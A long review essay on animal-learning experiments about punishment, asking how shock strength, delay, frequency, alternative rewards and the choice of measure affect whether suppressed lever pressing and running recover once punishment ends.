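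Hunger does not guarantee that an animal will try again, either. Church cites a 1944 experiment by Klee in which rats had to jump toward one of two places. The problem had no solution, because jumping brought food on half the trials and punishment on the other half. Some rats starved to death without jumping. The punishment was still in force, so the experiment did not test whether jumping would recover after punishment ended.

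### Solomon and the "legend"

Results like these led Solomon to attack the prevailing view that punishment does not really weaken habits and is a poor way to control behavior. In his presidential address to the Eastern Psychological Association in April 1963, he called this view a "legend" and traced it to Thorndike's 1931 book. Skinner had later argued for the same view, building on his experiment with the slapping lever. In *Walden Two*, his 1948 novel about an ideal community, a character says that "in the long run punishment doesn't reduce the probability" of an act. In a 1953 textbook, Skinner compared the survival of punished behavior to that of Freud's repressed wishes.

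Solomon admired the kindness behind this position but called its scientific basis "shabby". He thought that Skinner had generalized from a mild punisher and ignored contrary evidence already available in 1938. He also pointed out that Skinner had no conclusive evidence that reward has more powerful and longer-lasting effects than punishment. He blamed the legend for a shortage of research. Between 1930 and 1955, he said, psychologists had not been very adventurous in looking for punishments that worked, and many textbooks gave the subject a paragraph or two.

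The contrary evidence that Solomon cited from before 1938 consists mainly of experiments by Warden and Aylesworth, who found in 1927 that rats learned to choose correctly between two options faster and more reliably if wrong choices brought a shock as well as no food. This shows that punishment helps a rat learn which choice to make while the shocks continue. None of this evidence concerns recovery, however, so Skinner could have accepted it and still maintained that the punished choice would return after the shocks ended. Solomon's better evidence was the more recent work on intensity and the reports of lasting suppression from the 1960s.

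He was also defending a weaker claim than elimination, because he defined the effectiveness of punishment as how far it suppresses a response or speeds its extinction. He thought the evidence was insufficient to show whether the habit itself grows weaker. He asked how anyone could tell, when a punished response becomes rarer, whether the habit has weakened or another response has taken its place. He wrote that "Thorndike could not tell", and that neither could Guthrie, a psychologist who had explained both punishment and extinction as the replacement of one habit by another.

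Solomon did not think a strong shock was always enough, either. In his view, a rat that froze after a brief, intense shock for pressing a lever had learned to fear the lever, but once the shocks stopped, this fear should fade and the rat should soon press again. To suppress pressing for longer, he proposed continuing the shock until the rat huddled in a corner. The rat would then have to lose both its fear and its habit of huddling before it pressed again. Nobody had tested this when he gave the address. Boe and Church later found lasting reductions in pressing without training rats to huddle, though the rats may have picked up a similar habit on their own.

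At the end of the address, Solomon admitted that he had overstated some conclusions and said that researchers still knew too little about punishment to choose among the conflicting views. He concluded that Skinner's position was, "if correct at all, only conditionally correct".

### The animal that never finds out

A rat that has stopped pressing a lever cannot tell whether the shock has been switched off, because it doesn't get shocked either way. It could keep avoiding a harmless lever indefinitely, even though everything it learned about pressing is intact. Skinner used this argument to explain why four of his rats failed to recover, and it applies even more to strong shocks, because they stop the animal sooner.

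The argument also predicts Boe and Church's main result. If stronger shocks lead to fewer presses, the rat has fewer chances to discover that pressing is safe, so it should recover less. But a direct loss of learning that grew with shock strength would produce the same pattern, so the finding that deeper suppression went with poorer recovery cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

The rats shocked at 35 or 50 volts are more informative because they went on pressing during extinction and so could find out that the shocks were over. If they had held back only because they didn't know this, they should have made up the presses they had missed, but according to Silva no shocked group caught up. This is some evidence that the shocks erased part of the response. But rats that tried the lever also found that it no longer gave food. Their fear and their reason to press could have faded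 together, leaving them with a lower total even if the shocks had erased nothing. Skinner's theory rules this out because it assumes that only unrewarded presses use up the reserve, but without that assumption either explanation could account for the shortfall.

Bringing back the food removes one of these difficulties. In Silva's small replication, five of the six shocked rats went back to pressing at roughly their earlier rates once it earned food again. The sixth, one of three that had received 1.0 milliampere shocks, was still not pressing when the experiment ended. Food came only if a rat pressed, so this rat could not learn that pressing was now safe and produced food.

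In the conflict experiments that Solomon reviews, hungry rats learned to run down an alley to food and then received shocks near the goal. A typical rat stayed in the start box, set off toward the food and turned back, and hesitated or groomed itself. After the experimenter removed the shock, it eventually ran to the food again. A rat in an alley can go a little farther each time and find that nothing happens. It cannot test a lever gradually, because a press either occurs or does not, and this may be part of why suppressed lever pressing seems so durable.

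In the 1950s, Miller and colleagues tested rats that had completely stopped running down an alley after being shocked. When they put the rats in a similar alley, the rats ran again, without first learning that the old alley was safe. The new alley was different enough to weaken their fear but similar enough to prompt running. Punishment had therefore left the habit at least partly intact in these rats, even though they had stopped running completely. Solomon does not give the strength of the shocks, so the result may not extend to shocks as strong as Boe and Church's 220 volts.

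One way to find out would be to extend Estes's Experiment J, in which rats spent time in the box without a lever before testing. After punishment at each of Boe and Church's five voltages, an experimenter could give rats time in the box without the lever, then with a disconnected lever so that they got used to seeing and touching it. If rats shocked at 220 volts then pressed as often in extinction as rats that had never been shocked, fear would account for the shortfall. If they still pressed less, the case for a loss of learning would be much stronger, though a habit of staying away from the lever could have the same effect.

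## Which other conditions make suppression last?

Boe and Church varied only the strength of the shock. Azrin and Holz reviewed research on other conditions in their 1966 chapter. To suppress a response, they recommended an intense punisher that follows every response immediately and starts at full strength. They also advised reducing how much the animal wants the reward and giving it an unpunished way to earn the same reward.

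*Variables Related to Punishment Administration*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Idaho, covers the intensity, immediacy and certainty of punishment. According to the slides, an intense and immediate punisher can still fail if the animal is unlikely to receive it.

Most of the evidence for this advice comes from counting responses while the punishment was still in force, so it shows how much punishment suppressed the behavior. Few experimenters tested how long the suppression lasted after punishment ended.

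### How soon the punishment comes

In 1924 the behaviorist John Watson called it "ridiculous" to expect a beating in the evening to keep a child from repeating what they had done that morning. Church quotes the remark and then describes a 1959 experiment by Kamin that measured the effect of much shorter delays.

Kamin trained rats in a shuttlebox, a box with two halves. The rats first learned to avoid a 1.1-milliampere shock by crossing to the other half within ten seconds of a signal. Once a rat had avoided the shock eleven times in a row, staying put became safe and crossing during the signal brought a shock, either at once or after 10, 20, 30 or 40 seconds, depending on the group. The longer the delay, the more times the rats crossed before they stopped. Another group, which received no shocks for crossing, kept crossing considerably longer than even the 40-second group.

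A shock that comes 40 seconds after a response can still reduce it. Kamin attributed this to a general emotional effect of shock, much as Estes had. But the amount of suppression varied with the delay, so timing also matters, and fear of the box cannot be the whole explanation.

These results concern how quickly punishment stops a response. The shocks continued until the rats stopped crossing, and as Church describes it, the experiment included no later test of whether crossing returned. Kamin's rats had also learned to cross out of fear, and punishment can affect such responses in unusual ways. Solomon describes a 1961 experiment by Carlsmith in which rats learned to run to avoid either a shock or a loud horn, and then received one or the other for running. They stopped running sooner when the punishment differed from the stimulus they had learned to avoid. Solomon adds that punishing such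 a response with the original stimulus often strengthens it at first. Kamin used shock both to train crossing and to punish it, so the exact pattern of his results may not apply to a rat that presses a lever for food.

Delay does matter, however, for responses that earn food. Church describes an experiment by Mowrer and Ullman in which rats learned to go to a food cup and eat while a three-second buzzer sounded. The experimenters then shocked any rat that ate before the buzzer ended, so a rat had to wait only three seconds to eat safely. The shock came 3, 6 or 12 seconds after the buzzer began, and the later it came, the less often the rats waited. Warden and Diamond also found an effect of delay in a Y-shaped maze in 1931, but Bevan and Dukes did not find one in a maze in 1955.

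A signal can make up for a delay between a response and its punishment. Experimenters gave rats a choice of two bars and shocked them for pressing the one they preferred. A shock 24 seconds after the press shifted fewer choices to the other bar than an immediate shock did, but adding a signal between the press and the delayed shock made it about as effective as the immediate one. Without a signal, a delayed shock may be less effective because the rat does many other things before the shock and cannot tell which of them led to it.

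The Idaho slides also state that immediate punishment is no more effective than punishment within the first hour. Kamin's results contradict this, since differences in delay of less than a minute affected how soon his rats stopped.

None of these experiments shows that immediate punishment has longer-lasting effects. The closest evidence, from Hunt and Brady's experiment, suggests the opposite, since suppression lasted longer in rats shocked regardless of what they did than in rats shocked for pressing the lever. Church reports that the rats shocked regardless of their behavior mostly crouched, froze and defecated during the signal, while those shocked for pressing made incomplete movements toward pressing the lever.

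The rats that froze recovered more slowly, even though they could learn that the shocks were over without pressing. Their shocks had come at the end of the signal whether or not they pressed, so every signal that ended without a shock was evidence that the danger had passed. The rats shocked for pressing had to press to get the same evidence, so a lack of evidence does not explain why the frozen rats took longer to recover.

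The comparison is flawed because the longer-lasting effect may have come from a larger number of shocks. Rats whose shocks depended on pressing could avoid them by not pressing, whereas the other rats received two shocks at the end of every signal. Even so, Church concluded from this experiment and a similar one with pigeons that when shocks depend on a response, they suppress that response more and other behavior less, and their effect wears off sooner. If a long delay works by loosening the connection between response and shock, it might make suppression both weaker and longer-lasting.

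### How often punishment follows the response

Punishing every response suppresses it more than punishing some responses. In a 1963 experiment, Azrin, Holz and Hake varied the number of responses per shock, and suppression weakened as that number rose. Appel's 1968 experiment produced a similar result. According to the abstract on Behaviorist Book Club, the rats pressed less when shocks were more frequent, across a wide range of shock intensities.

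*Shock as Punishment in a Picture-Naming Task With Retarded Children* (1971) describes an attempt to apply the laboratory findings to two severely disabled boys, aged five and six, in a Canadian hospital. The boys earned tokens for naming pictures correctly. In one half of each session, the experimenters also gave them a brief shock to the calf for a wrong answer, a failure to answer or five seconds of inattention. When every lapse brought a shock, both boys were more attentive and made fewer errors than in the half without shocks. When only every second lapse brought one, the shocks helped one boy but not the other. For the boy they helped, the benefit generally shrank when only every fourth lapse brought a shock. These results agree with those from animals, but two children are too few to establish much. The experimenters also said "no" and drew a large X after each lapse that did not bring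 a shock, which may have been a mild punishment.

All of this evidence concerns how strongly punishment suppresses a behavior. Storms and Boroczi's two-week retest is better evidence of how long suppression lasts, because some of their rats had received a shock for every press and others for as few as one press in eight. They report that several of the rats shocked least often did not resume pressing, although the rats shocked for every press should have been the slowest to resume if consistent punishment made suppression last. They also found that occasional punishment was less effective than punishing every press, but only when the shocks were short. Their abstract does not give the number of rats in each group that resumed, so it cannot show that suppression lasts longer after occasional punishment. It does show that suppression can last for two weeks when only some presses were punished.

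One possible explanation is that a rat has more trouble noticing when occasional punishment ends. The first safe press is new to a rat that was shocked for every press, but a rat that was shocked for every eighth press has already made many runs of seven safe presses, so a few more give it little reason to think that the shocks have stopped. If it presses the lever only now and then, it could take a long time to find out.

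Occasional punishment can also make a response harder to get rid of. In *The effect of intensity and frequency of intermittent punishment in acquisition*, Linden (1976) trained 84 rats to run down an alley for a food pellet, six times a day. After four days, some rats received a tenth-of-a-second shock just after they picked up the pellet, on two, three or four of the six daily trials. The shocks were 150 or 175 volts (about 0.6 or 0.7 milliamperes). Other rats received no shocks but found no food on two, three or four of the trials, and a control group received food every time and no shocks. After ten days of this, Linden withheld both food and shocks for another ten days and measured how quickly the rats ran.

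Every group that had received shocks kept running longer than the control group. The shocks had slowed most of these groups at first, but they had returned to normal speed while the shocks continued, usually within about four days. Boe and Church, who punished their rats during extinction rather than training, had found the opposite.

The effect depended on how strong and how frequent the shocks were, as the following ranking shows. For comparison, the ranking also includes the rats that had sometimes found no food.

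| Event during training | On 2 of 6 trials | On 3 of 6 trials | On 4 of 6 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No food | 4th | 2nd | 1st (most persistent) |
| 150-volt shock | 7th | 3rd | 6th |
| 175-volt shock | 5th | 8th | 9th |

The control group ranked tenth. With the stronger shock, more frequent punishment left the rats less persistent, as one would expect from the standard advice. But even the rats that received the strongest and most frequent shocks ran longer than the control group. In an earlier experiment, Linden had found no extra persistence after 125-volt shocks, which were too weak to slow the rats down.

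Linden, following a theory by the psychologist Abram Amsel, proposes that a rat that runs despite its fear and finds food learns to keep running when afraid. When the food stops, the rat feels frustration, which is similar enough to fear that the rat keeps running. A rat given a shock too weak to frighten it doesn't learn to do this. The theory also explains why rats that sometimes found no food were so persistent, since they had learned to keep running when frustrated.

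Storms and Boroczi's rats stopped pressing, while Linden's kept running and finding food. This difference probably matters more than how often the rats were shocked. Occasional punishment strong enough to stop an animal may suppress the behavior for weeks, but if the animal continues and is rewarded for continuing, the punishment can make the habit more durable than it would have been without punishment.

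### Starting at full strength

The same process could explain why, according to Solomon, gradually increasing a shock's intensity tends to suppress a response less effectively than starting at the final level. Solomon also cites a 1960 paper by Miller for the finding that an intense punisher works better when it is new than when the animal is used to it. A rat that gets a weak shock keeps running and gets its food. When the shock becomes slightly stronger, the rat has already practiced running despite a shock, and it gets its food again. By the time the shock is strong enough to have stopped a rat new to shock at once, this rat may have learned to put up with it.

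An animal can come to treat shock as a sign of food. Solomon notes that if an animal has received shocks together with food during training, shocking it in extinction can make it respond for longer. He also contrasts two procedures with cats that differ only in whether the shock comes before or after the cat starts eating. A cat shocked while eating cries out, retreats and is slow to eat there again. But if the shock comes first and signals that food is available, the cat may start eating within five seconds of it, with no apparent loss of appetite.

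Solomon does not report a comparison of gradual and sudden punishment after the shocks ended, so any difference in how long suppression lasts must be inferred. An animal that has adapted to gradually increasing shocks is still responding, so it will discover immediately that they have stopped, while an animal that quit responding at the first strong shock may never find out. Suppression should therefore last longer after a sudden start. Researchers could test this by raising the shocks gradually for one group and starting another at the same final intensity, then stopping the shocks and following both groups for several weeks.

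### Another way to get the reward

The rats in Boe and Church's experiment could get food only by pressing a single lever. Solomon believed that this kind of arrangement explained why suppression was temporary in many experiments. The animal had to "take a chance or go hungry", so how soon it resumed the punished response depended mainly on its hunger and the strength of the shock.

Solomon's main evidence was a 1943 experiment by Whiting and Mowrer. They rewarded animals for taking one route to food, then punished them for taking it. When the animals stopped, the experimenters opened a new route to food, and the animals did not go back to the old one. Solomon concluded that when a new response leads to the old goal, a very mild punisher can have very long-lasting effects. Church cites the same experiment more cautiously, as evidence that punishment may help animals switch faster from one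 choice to another.

If Solomon is right, a weak punisher combined with a safe alternative route to food can suppress a behavior for longer than a much stronger punisher used alone. But an animal with a safe route has no reason to try the old one, so an experimenter would have to close the new route to see whether the suppression had lasted. Solomon does not mention such a test in his account.

In what Solomon called preliminary observations, he and his colleagues swatted laboratory-raised puppies with a newspaper for eating horsemeat and rewarded them for eating pellets. The puppies ate the pellets eagerly, but when they had only horsemeat, they starved to death without eating it. The suppression therefore lasted after the alternative was gone, even though the punishment was only a swat with a newspaper. Solomon gives no numbers, and eating seems unusually easy to suppress in dogs, as Lichtenstein's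 experiment also suggests. It is uncertain whether a rat would stop pressing a lever so completely.

There is better evidence that an alternative deepens suppression while punishment continues. Muenzinger reported in 1934 that rats learning to choose between a black card and a white card made an average of 10.8 errors in 100 trials if they were shocked for wrong choices, compared with 30.0 if they were not. The current was only 0.15 milliamperes, weaker than any that Boe and Church used. However, Church also mentions that Muenzinger's rats learned faster if they were shocked for correct choices than if they received no shocks. The shock therefore cannot have helped only by suppressing the choice it followed. It may also make the rat slow down and look at the cards.

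According to *Shock as Punishment in a Picture-Naming Task With Retarded Children*, Azrin and Holz concluded that mild punishment can be quite effective at eliminating an undesirable behavior if an unpunished alternative earns a reward. "Eliminating" here means reducing the behavior, without testing whether it returns. They valued this approach partly because strong punishment can also make people or animals aggressive or drive them away from whoever is punishing them.

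Pelloux, Murray and Everitt (2014), in *Differential vulnerability to the punishment of cocaine related behaviours*, tested how an alternative reward affected rats that worked for cocaine. Each cycle began with a "seeking" lever. The first press after an unpredictable interval, averaging two minutes, replaced it with a "taking" lever, and one press on that lever delivered cocaine into a vein. In a random half of the cycles, the rat received a half-second, 0.5-milliampere shock instead of cocaine. The shock followed seeking for some groups and taking for others. Some rats could also get sugar water at any time during seeking or taking by poking their noses into a dispenser.

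Punishing the rats for taking cocaine suppressed their behavior less than punishing them for seeking it, but the two worked equally well when sugar water was available. Rats punished for taking had chosen cocaine almost exclusively before the shocks began, but they came to work mostly for sugar water. Pelloux and colleagues suggest that sugar water gave the rats something to do in place of the punished response, and that punishing taking had been less effective without it because the rats had no such alternative.

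In their second experiment, Pelloux and colleagues first gave rats access to cocaine for either one hour or six hours a day. Without sugar water, cocaine seeking was harder to suppress in the six-hour rats. With it, the two groups' averages did not differ, but a minority of rats still made more than a hundred seeking responses per session despite the shocks. These rats were more common after six-hour access, and sugar water did not make them rarer, even though they worked for sugar about as much as the other rats did. An alternative reward therefore helped suppress cocaine seeking in most rats, but not in those most resistant to punishment.

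The shocks continued through all eight punishment sessions, and the experiment ended there. Like Muenzinger's results, these say nothing about durability.

### The strength of the response and of the motive

Strong responses resist punishment better than weak ones. Solomon calls a response strong if an animal keeps making it for a long time after the reward stops. Extra training often makes a response weaker in this sense, and Solomon cites Karsh and Miller for the finding that it also makes the response easier to suppress with punishment. Estes's Experiment F seems to contradict this finding, but it lacked a suitable comparison group.

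How often a behavior is rewarded may affect its suppression less than one would expect. In a 1968 experiment by Holz, pigeons pecked a key for food on variable-interval schedules that averaged either 30 seconds or three minutes, and every hundredth peck brought a mild shock. Behaviorist Book Club's *Punishment and rate of positive reinforcement*, a short summary of the paper, reports that the shock reduced pecking by the same percentage on both schedules. If the reduction were half, a bird that pecked 60 times a minute would fall to 30, and a bird that pecked 20 times would fall to 10. The first bird would still peck more than the second did before punishment, so it might look more resistant even though the proportional effect was the same.

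The kind of reward seems to matter. In Pelloux and colleagues' first experiment, rats working for sugar water cut back much more under punishment than rats working for cocaine. The comparison is imperfect because the cocaine rats waited ten minutes after each reward for the next cycle, while the sugar rats waited only 20 seconds, and cocaine may affect how a rat reacts to shock. But the six-hour rats were also harder to suppress than the one-hour rats, even though both groups had the same drug and waiting time. This supports the view that an animal's history with a reward affects how well it resists punishment.

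Solomon says that when an animal has no other source of food, its hunger and the intensity of the punishment are the crucial variables in predicting whether it will recover from suppression. Hunger matters because a hungrier animal has more to gain by trying the response again, and one unpunished try can be enough to start its recovery.

Solomon reports that an animal punished for touching a food source may stay close to it when slightly hungry but move farther away when very hungry, even though the hungrier animal is more likely to touch it eventually. Hunt and Schlosberg saw this effect in 1950 in rats that received shocks from their water supply, and Solomon's laboratory saw it in other experiments, but he did not know what conditions produced it. The hungrier animal would seem more suppressed if an experimenter used distance to measure fear, but less suppressed if the experimenter counted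 touches.

### "Intense, immediate and consistent"

There is good evidence that punishing strongly, immediately and consistently, as the standard advice recommends, makes a behavior rare while punishment continues. Only the advice about strength has much direct evidence that it makes suppression last. Stronger shocks led to less recovery in Estes's experiments and in Boe and Church's. The closest comparison for immediacy found longer-lasting effects from shocks that had no connection with the response. The two-week retest showed no clear advantage in punishing every response.

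Immediate and consistent punishment might prolong suppression indirectly, because the animal stops responding sooner and has less chance to discover that responding is no longer punished. But this suppression depends on the animal never trying again, and hunger or the loss of another food source could lead it to try.

Rewarding an alternative behavior may do more to make suppression last than punishing immediately or consistently, although the short recipe omits it. It can work with a mild punisher, and it removes the animal's main reason for returning to the punished behavior. However, there is little evidence that its effects last, and most of it comes from Solomon's brief descriptions.

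| Condition | Effect on depth during punishment | Effect on durability afterwards | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger shock | Deeper | Less recovery | Good for depth, fair for durability |
| Shorter delay | Deeper in most experiments | Unknown; shocks unrelated to the response had longer effects | Good for depth, indirect for durability |
| Shock for every response | Deeper, at least with short shocks | No clear advantage after two weeks | Good for depth; one experiment on durability |
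| Full strength from the start | Deeper | Probably longer, by inference | Fair for depth, no direct evidence on durability |
| Rewarded alternative | Deeper in most animals | Reportedly long, even with mild punishment | Good for depth; brief secondhand reports on durability |
| Weaker response or motive | Deeper, though the rate of reward may not matter | Hunger is said to speed recovery | Mixed for depth, weak for durability |

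## Why do experiments on recovery disagree?

After mild punishment, Skinner's and Estes's rats made up the presses they had missed, but Boe and Church's rats did not. The strength of the punisher is the obvious explanation, since stronger shocks led to less recovery within Boe and Church's experiment. But the three experiments also measured recovery in different ways. And in all three, punishment began only after the food had stopped, so the rats may have taken the punishment as a sign that pressing no longer earned food. Recent experiments, most of them by psychologists connected with the Federal University of Pará in Brazil, help separate these explanations because several include figures for each rat.

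### Hot air and electric shock

Shock can make a rat freeze, which stops it from pressing a lever regardless of what it has learned. Mayer and Carvalho Neto (2016), in *A Systematic Replication of Skinner (1938) Using a Hot Air Blast*, therefore repeated Skinner's experiment with household hair dryers, which do not make rats freeze. Six thirsty rats pressed a lever for water in three sessions on a four-minute fixed-interval schedule, then had two two-hour extinction sessions. For three of the rats, each press in the first ten minutes of extinction turned on two dryers for five seconds, which heated the box by about 4°C.

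The punished rats made an average of 14 presses in those ten minutes, compared with 80 for the unpunished rats. (The article's text gives 95, but its table shows that this was one rat's count.) By the end of the second session, the punished rats had made an average of 649 presses and the unpunished rats 652. This closely matches Skinner's result, but the punished rats' individual totals were 451, 659 and 836, so the closeness of the averages must be partly due to chance.

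Figueira (2015), in *Punição*, also followed Skinner's timetable, but gave a 1.0-milliampere shock for every press in the first ten minutes. The ten punished rats averaged 54 presses over the four hours of extinction, and the ten unpunished rats averaged 257. Nine of the punished rats pressed less than the least active unpunished rat.

During punishment, hot air reduced pressing by about 83 percent and shock by about 86 percent compared with the unpunished rats, but only the effect of the shock lasted. Silva, Carvalho Neto and Soares Filho (2024), in *Efeitos da Punição com Jato de Ar Quente (JAQ) Durante a Extinção*, suggest that hot air is a mild or moderate punisher, partly because rats recover from it. This reasoning is circular, like Silva's guess about the strength of Estes's shock. An independent test would vary the heat, but the equipment has only one heat setting.

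The two experiments also differed in other ways. Mayer and Carvalho Neto's rats were of a different strain, worked for water instead of food, and had already been through extinction once in an undergraduate course. The comparison therefore isolates the punisher's effect less well than Boe and Church's experiment, whose groups differed only in voltage.

Figueira ran a second experiment to test whether it mattered that the rat's own presses caused the shocks. Thirty rats had ten sessions with food, to make their pressing steadier, and then five hours of extinction. Ten were shocked for pressing in the first ten minutes. Another ten were each paired with a punished rat and shocked whenever it was, regardless of what they were doing. The last ten were not shocked. The punished rats averaged 85 presses in extinction, their partners 538 and the unshocked rats 568.

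These averages suggest that shocks have a lasting effect only if pressing causes them, but one of the partner rats made 1,538 presses, which raised its group's average considerably. The median was about 370 for the partners and 557 for the unpunished rats, so shocks unrelated to pressing may have had some lasting effect too. Partners that happened to be shocked soon after a press tended to press less in extinction, which suggests that some were punished by accident. In a second experiment that Figueira describes, Boe and Church had also found that rats recovered better from shocks unrelated to pressing. Hunt and Brady had found the opposite, though their rats received the unrelated shocks at the end of a signal.

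In Figueira's second experiment, the table shows no presses during the punishment period for seven of the ten punished rats, but a rat that never pressed could not have been shocked for pressing. The first experiment's records don't have this problem, so it is the better evidence that a 1.0-milliampere shock can suppress pressing for hours after the shock ends.

### Three ways to measure recovery

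Skinner compared average totals, Estes corrected the averages for earlier differences in pressing, and Boe and Church used median percentages of earlier pressing. Silva applied all three measures to the same nine rats. Three rats received no shocks. The others received shocks on Boe and Church's timetable, three at 0.5 milliamperes and three at 1.0 milliampere. The table shows each group's results after nine hours of extinction.

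| Measure | No shock | 0.5 mA | 1.0 mA | 0.5 mA group relative to no shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skinner: mean presses | 302 | 130.33 | 129.33 | 43% |
| Estes: mean presses, corrected | 302 | 205.41 | 137.43 | 68% |
| Boe and Church: median percentage | 70.16 | 59.2 | 12.43 | 84% |

The stronger shock seems to have had a much more lasting effect by Boe and Church's measure, since the 0.5-milliampere rats had recovered most of the way and the 1.0-milliampere rats hardly at all. But doubling the current seems to have made no difference by Skinner's measure, because the two groups were equally far behind.

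The discrepancy has two causes. The 0.5-milliampere rats had pressed less than the others even before the shocks, averaging 287 presses in the last session with food, compared with 452 for the unshocked rats. In a simple count, this earlier difference looks like an effect of punishment. In the 1.0-milliampere group, one rat made 314 of the group's 388 presses in extinction. That rat raised the group's mean to the level of the 0.5-milliampere group but had little effect on the median.

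With only three rats in a group, however, the median is the middle rat's score. The 59.2 percent figure comes from one rat that pressed 201 times in the last session with food and 119 times in extinction. If we average the percentages instead, the three groups end at about 68, 48 and 24 percent, and the 0.5-milliampere group's score is 70 percent of the unshocked group's rather than 84 percent.

Neither shocked group caught up on any measure. But by Silva's statistical test, differences this large between the groups' mean totals would arise by chance about one time in seven even if the shocks had no lasting effect (p = 0.14). The results from these nine rats help show how the measures work, but they can't establish what a 0.5-milliampere shock does.

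The choice of measure matters most when the groups end up close together. In the last session with food, Mayer and Carvalho Neto's punished rats pressed 867 times on average and their unpunished rats 731 times. Estes's correction would reduce the punished rats' total in extinction from 649 to about 547, below the unpunished rats' 652. By Boe and Church's measure, the punished rats end at 70 percent and the unpunished rats at 89 percent. The same six rats therefore show full recovery by Skinner's measure and incomplete recovery by the other two.

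Even the choice between a mean and a median can change how large the effect of punishment appears. Silva's thesis also includes twelve rats that followed Boe and Church's timetable, six of them punished with hot air. The median percentages were 63 for the unpunished rats and 46 for the punished rats. Silva and colleagues later published the same rats' results as means of 68 and 60, which reduced the gap from about 17 percentage points to 8. They found no good statistical evidence of a difference.

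The choice of measure makes little difference when the effect is large. In Figueira's first experiment, the punished rats reached 21 percent of the unpunished rats' total by Skinner's measure and 19 percent by a version of Boe and Church's percentage.

Correcting for earlier pressing is reasonable, but it assumes that a rat that presses twice as much for food will also press twice as much in extinction. Among Figueira's unpunished rats, pressing for food was only loosely related to pressing in extinction. One rat made 594 presses in the last session with food and 191 in extinction, while another made 406 and then 316. Matching the groups before punishment starts, as Silva recommends, would be better because it leaves little to correct.

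### Equal rates at the end of extinction

Silva also compared how often the rats pressed in each session separately. In the last hour of extinction, the median was four presses in the unshocked group, three in the 0.5-milliampere group and four in the 1.0-milliampere group. Silva concluded that by this measure the shocked rats had recovered and the groups had become almost equal. But the unshocked rats had also nearly stopped pressing by then, so the match is weak evidence of recovery.

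Testing for recovery in extinction, when pressing earns no food, can be misleading. One of Silva's rats had received 0.5-milliampere shocks and another 1.0-milliampere shocks, and neither pressed at all in the last hour of extinction. When pressing earned food again, the first rat made 211 presses in an hour and the second made one.

The period just after the shocks stop is more informative, because the unshocked rats are still pressing. In Silva's experiment, the median for the 0.5-milliampere group rose from 26 presses in the first session to 36 in the second, while the unshocked group's fell from 127 to 67. As in Estes's Experiment F, the rise suggests that the shocks had been suppressing the response. But the 1.0-milliampere group's median fell from 23 to 5.

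The rats punished with hot air recovered more in this period. In the session with punishment, they pressed at 13 percent of their earlier rate, compared with 33 percent for the unpunished rats. In the next session they rose to 21 percent while the unpunished rats fell to 14 percent, so on average the punished rats pressed more, as Estes's compensatory recovery requires. But the difference was small compared with the variation between rats, and it did not last long enough for the punished rats to make up the presses they had missed.

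### Shock as a signal

A shock can also signal whether food is available, as Holz and Azrin showed in 1961. Kling's *Punishment Correlations in a Multiple Schedule* (1970) describes the usual test. Experimenters first punish responding while it also earns food. Later, when responding no longer earns food, they add punishment and see whether the animal responds more. If it does, the shock must be acting as a signal for food, since its unpleasantness alone would make the animal respond less.

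Azrin and Holz explain Estes's results by proposing that the rats took shock as a sign that there was no food, and the end of the shocks as a sign that the conditions of training had returned.

Punishment does not always act as a signal. Kling trained animals to respond for food in two alternating conditions, one of which gave food more often, and punished responding in only one of them. Kling found no sign that the animals used the punishment as a signal, either after switching it to the other condition or after stopping the food. Kling favored the explanation that the animals could already tell the two conditions apart, so the shock gave them no new information. The rats in the recovery experiments may have had more use for a signal, because nothing else indicated when the food stopped.

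Responding can also rise after punishment for reasons unrelated to signaling. In Rachlin (1966), *Recovery of responses during mild punishment*, pigeons pecked for food in two alternating conditions and received mild shocks for pecking in one of them. They eventually pecked equally fast in both. When the food and shocks then stopped together, the birds took longer to stop pecking in the condition that had brought shocks. These shocks had come alongside food, so their absence gave the birds no reason to expect food. The birds probably pecked more because pecking no longer hurt.

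In a study first published online in 2022, Shahan and colleagues tested the signal explanation with an experiment similar to Estes's. Three groups of rats pressed for food in the first of four phases and received no food after that. The groups differed in when pressing brought shocks.

| Group | Phase 1: food | Phase 2: no food | Phase 3: no food | Phase 4: no food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Shock | Shock | No shock | No shock |
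| B | Shock | No shock | Shock | No shock |
| C | No shock | Shock | No shock | No shock |

Group C had the same sequence as Estes's rats. Shock began when the food stopped, so it could signal that there was no food. The rats in groups A and B had received shocks while earning food, so shock could not have the same meaning for them. In group B, shock might even have become a signal for food, in which case its return in phase 3 should have increased pressing.

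Shahan and colleagues found some evidence that shock acted as a signal in group C. Otherwise, pressing fell when the shocks began and rose when they ended, seemingly because the shocks were unpleasant. According to Silva and colleagues, pressing rose abruptly in group C when the shocks stopped, but more gradually and by less in the groups that had received shocks along with food. So signaling probably exaggerated the recovery Estes saw, but rats also recover without it.

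Shahan and colleagues also question Skinner's and Estes's conclusion that reward and punishment work differently. They accept that the effects of punishment may often be temporary, but they reject the assumption that reward directly strengthens a response. The effects of reward can also be temporary, since a rat that stops getting food for pressing eventually stops pressing, just as one that stops getting shocks for pressing may start again. Behavior changes in both cases when the consequences change, so recovery after punishment does not by itself show that punishment is the weaker or less direct process.

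### How much each explanation accounts for

Differences in shock strength account for the largest part of the disagreement. Boe and Church used the same timetable and measure for all their groups, and recovery still depended on the voltage. Figueira found that strong shocks produced a large and lasting reduction by either measure. Boe and Church's estimate that Estes used only about 17 to 35 volts is a guess, but it would explain why his rats recovered and theirs did not.

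The choice of measure explains less of the disagreement. Estes had already corrected for earlier lever pressing, so Boe and Church's use of percentages is unlikely to be the main reason their result differed. But the measure can determine whether a mild punisher appears to have a lasting effect. Boe and Church did not publish figures for individual rats, so nobody can recalculate their results for the weakest shocks the way Silva's tables allow.

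Signaling does not explain why the experiments disagree, because Skinner, Estes, Boe and Church, and Figueira all started punishment when food was no longer available. If their rats took punishment as a sign that there was no food, pressing should have increased in every experiment once punishment ended. Signaling could explain the disagreement only if its effect depended on the strength of the punisher. For example, a strong shock might leave a rat too frightened to press even when the end of the shocks suggests that food is back.

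Some of the disagreement remains even when the punisher is the same. E. M. N. Silva and Carvalho Neto (2022), in *Effect of Baseline VI on Operant Extinction Preceded by Punishment in Rats*, trained six rats on a variable-interval schedule and punished half of them with hot air. The punished rats ended with more presses than the unpunished ones. Across the three hot-air experiments, the punished rats' average total was higher than that of the unpunished rats in one, level with it in another and lower in the third.

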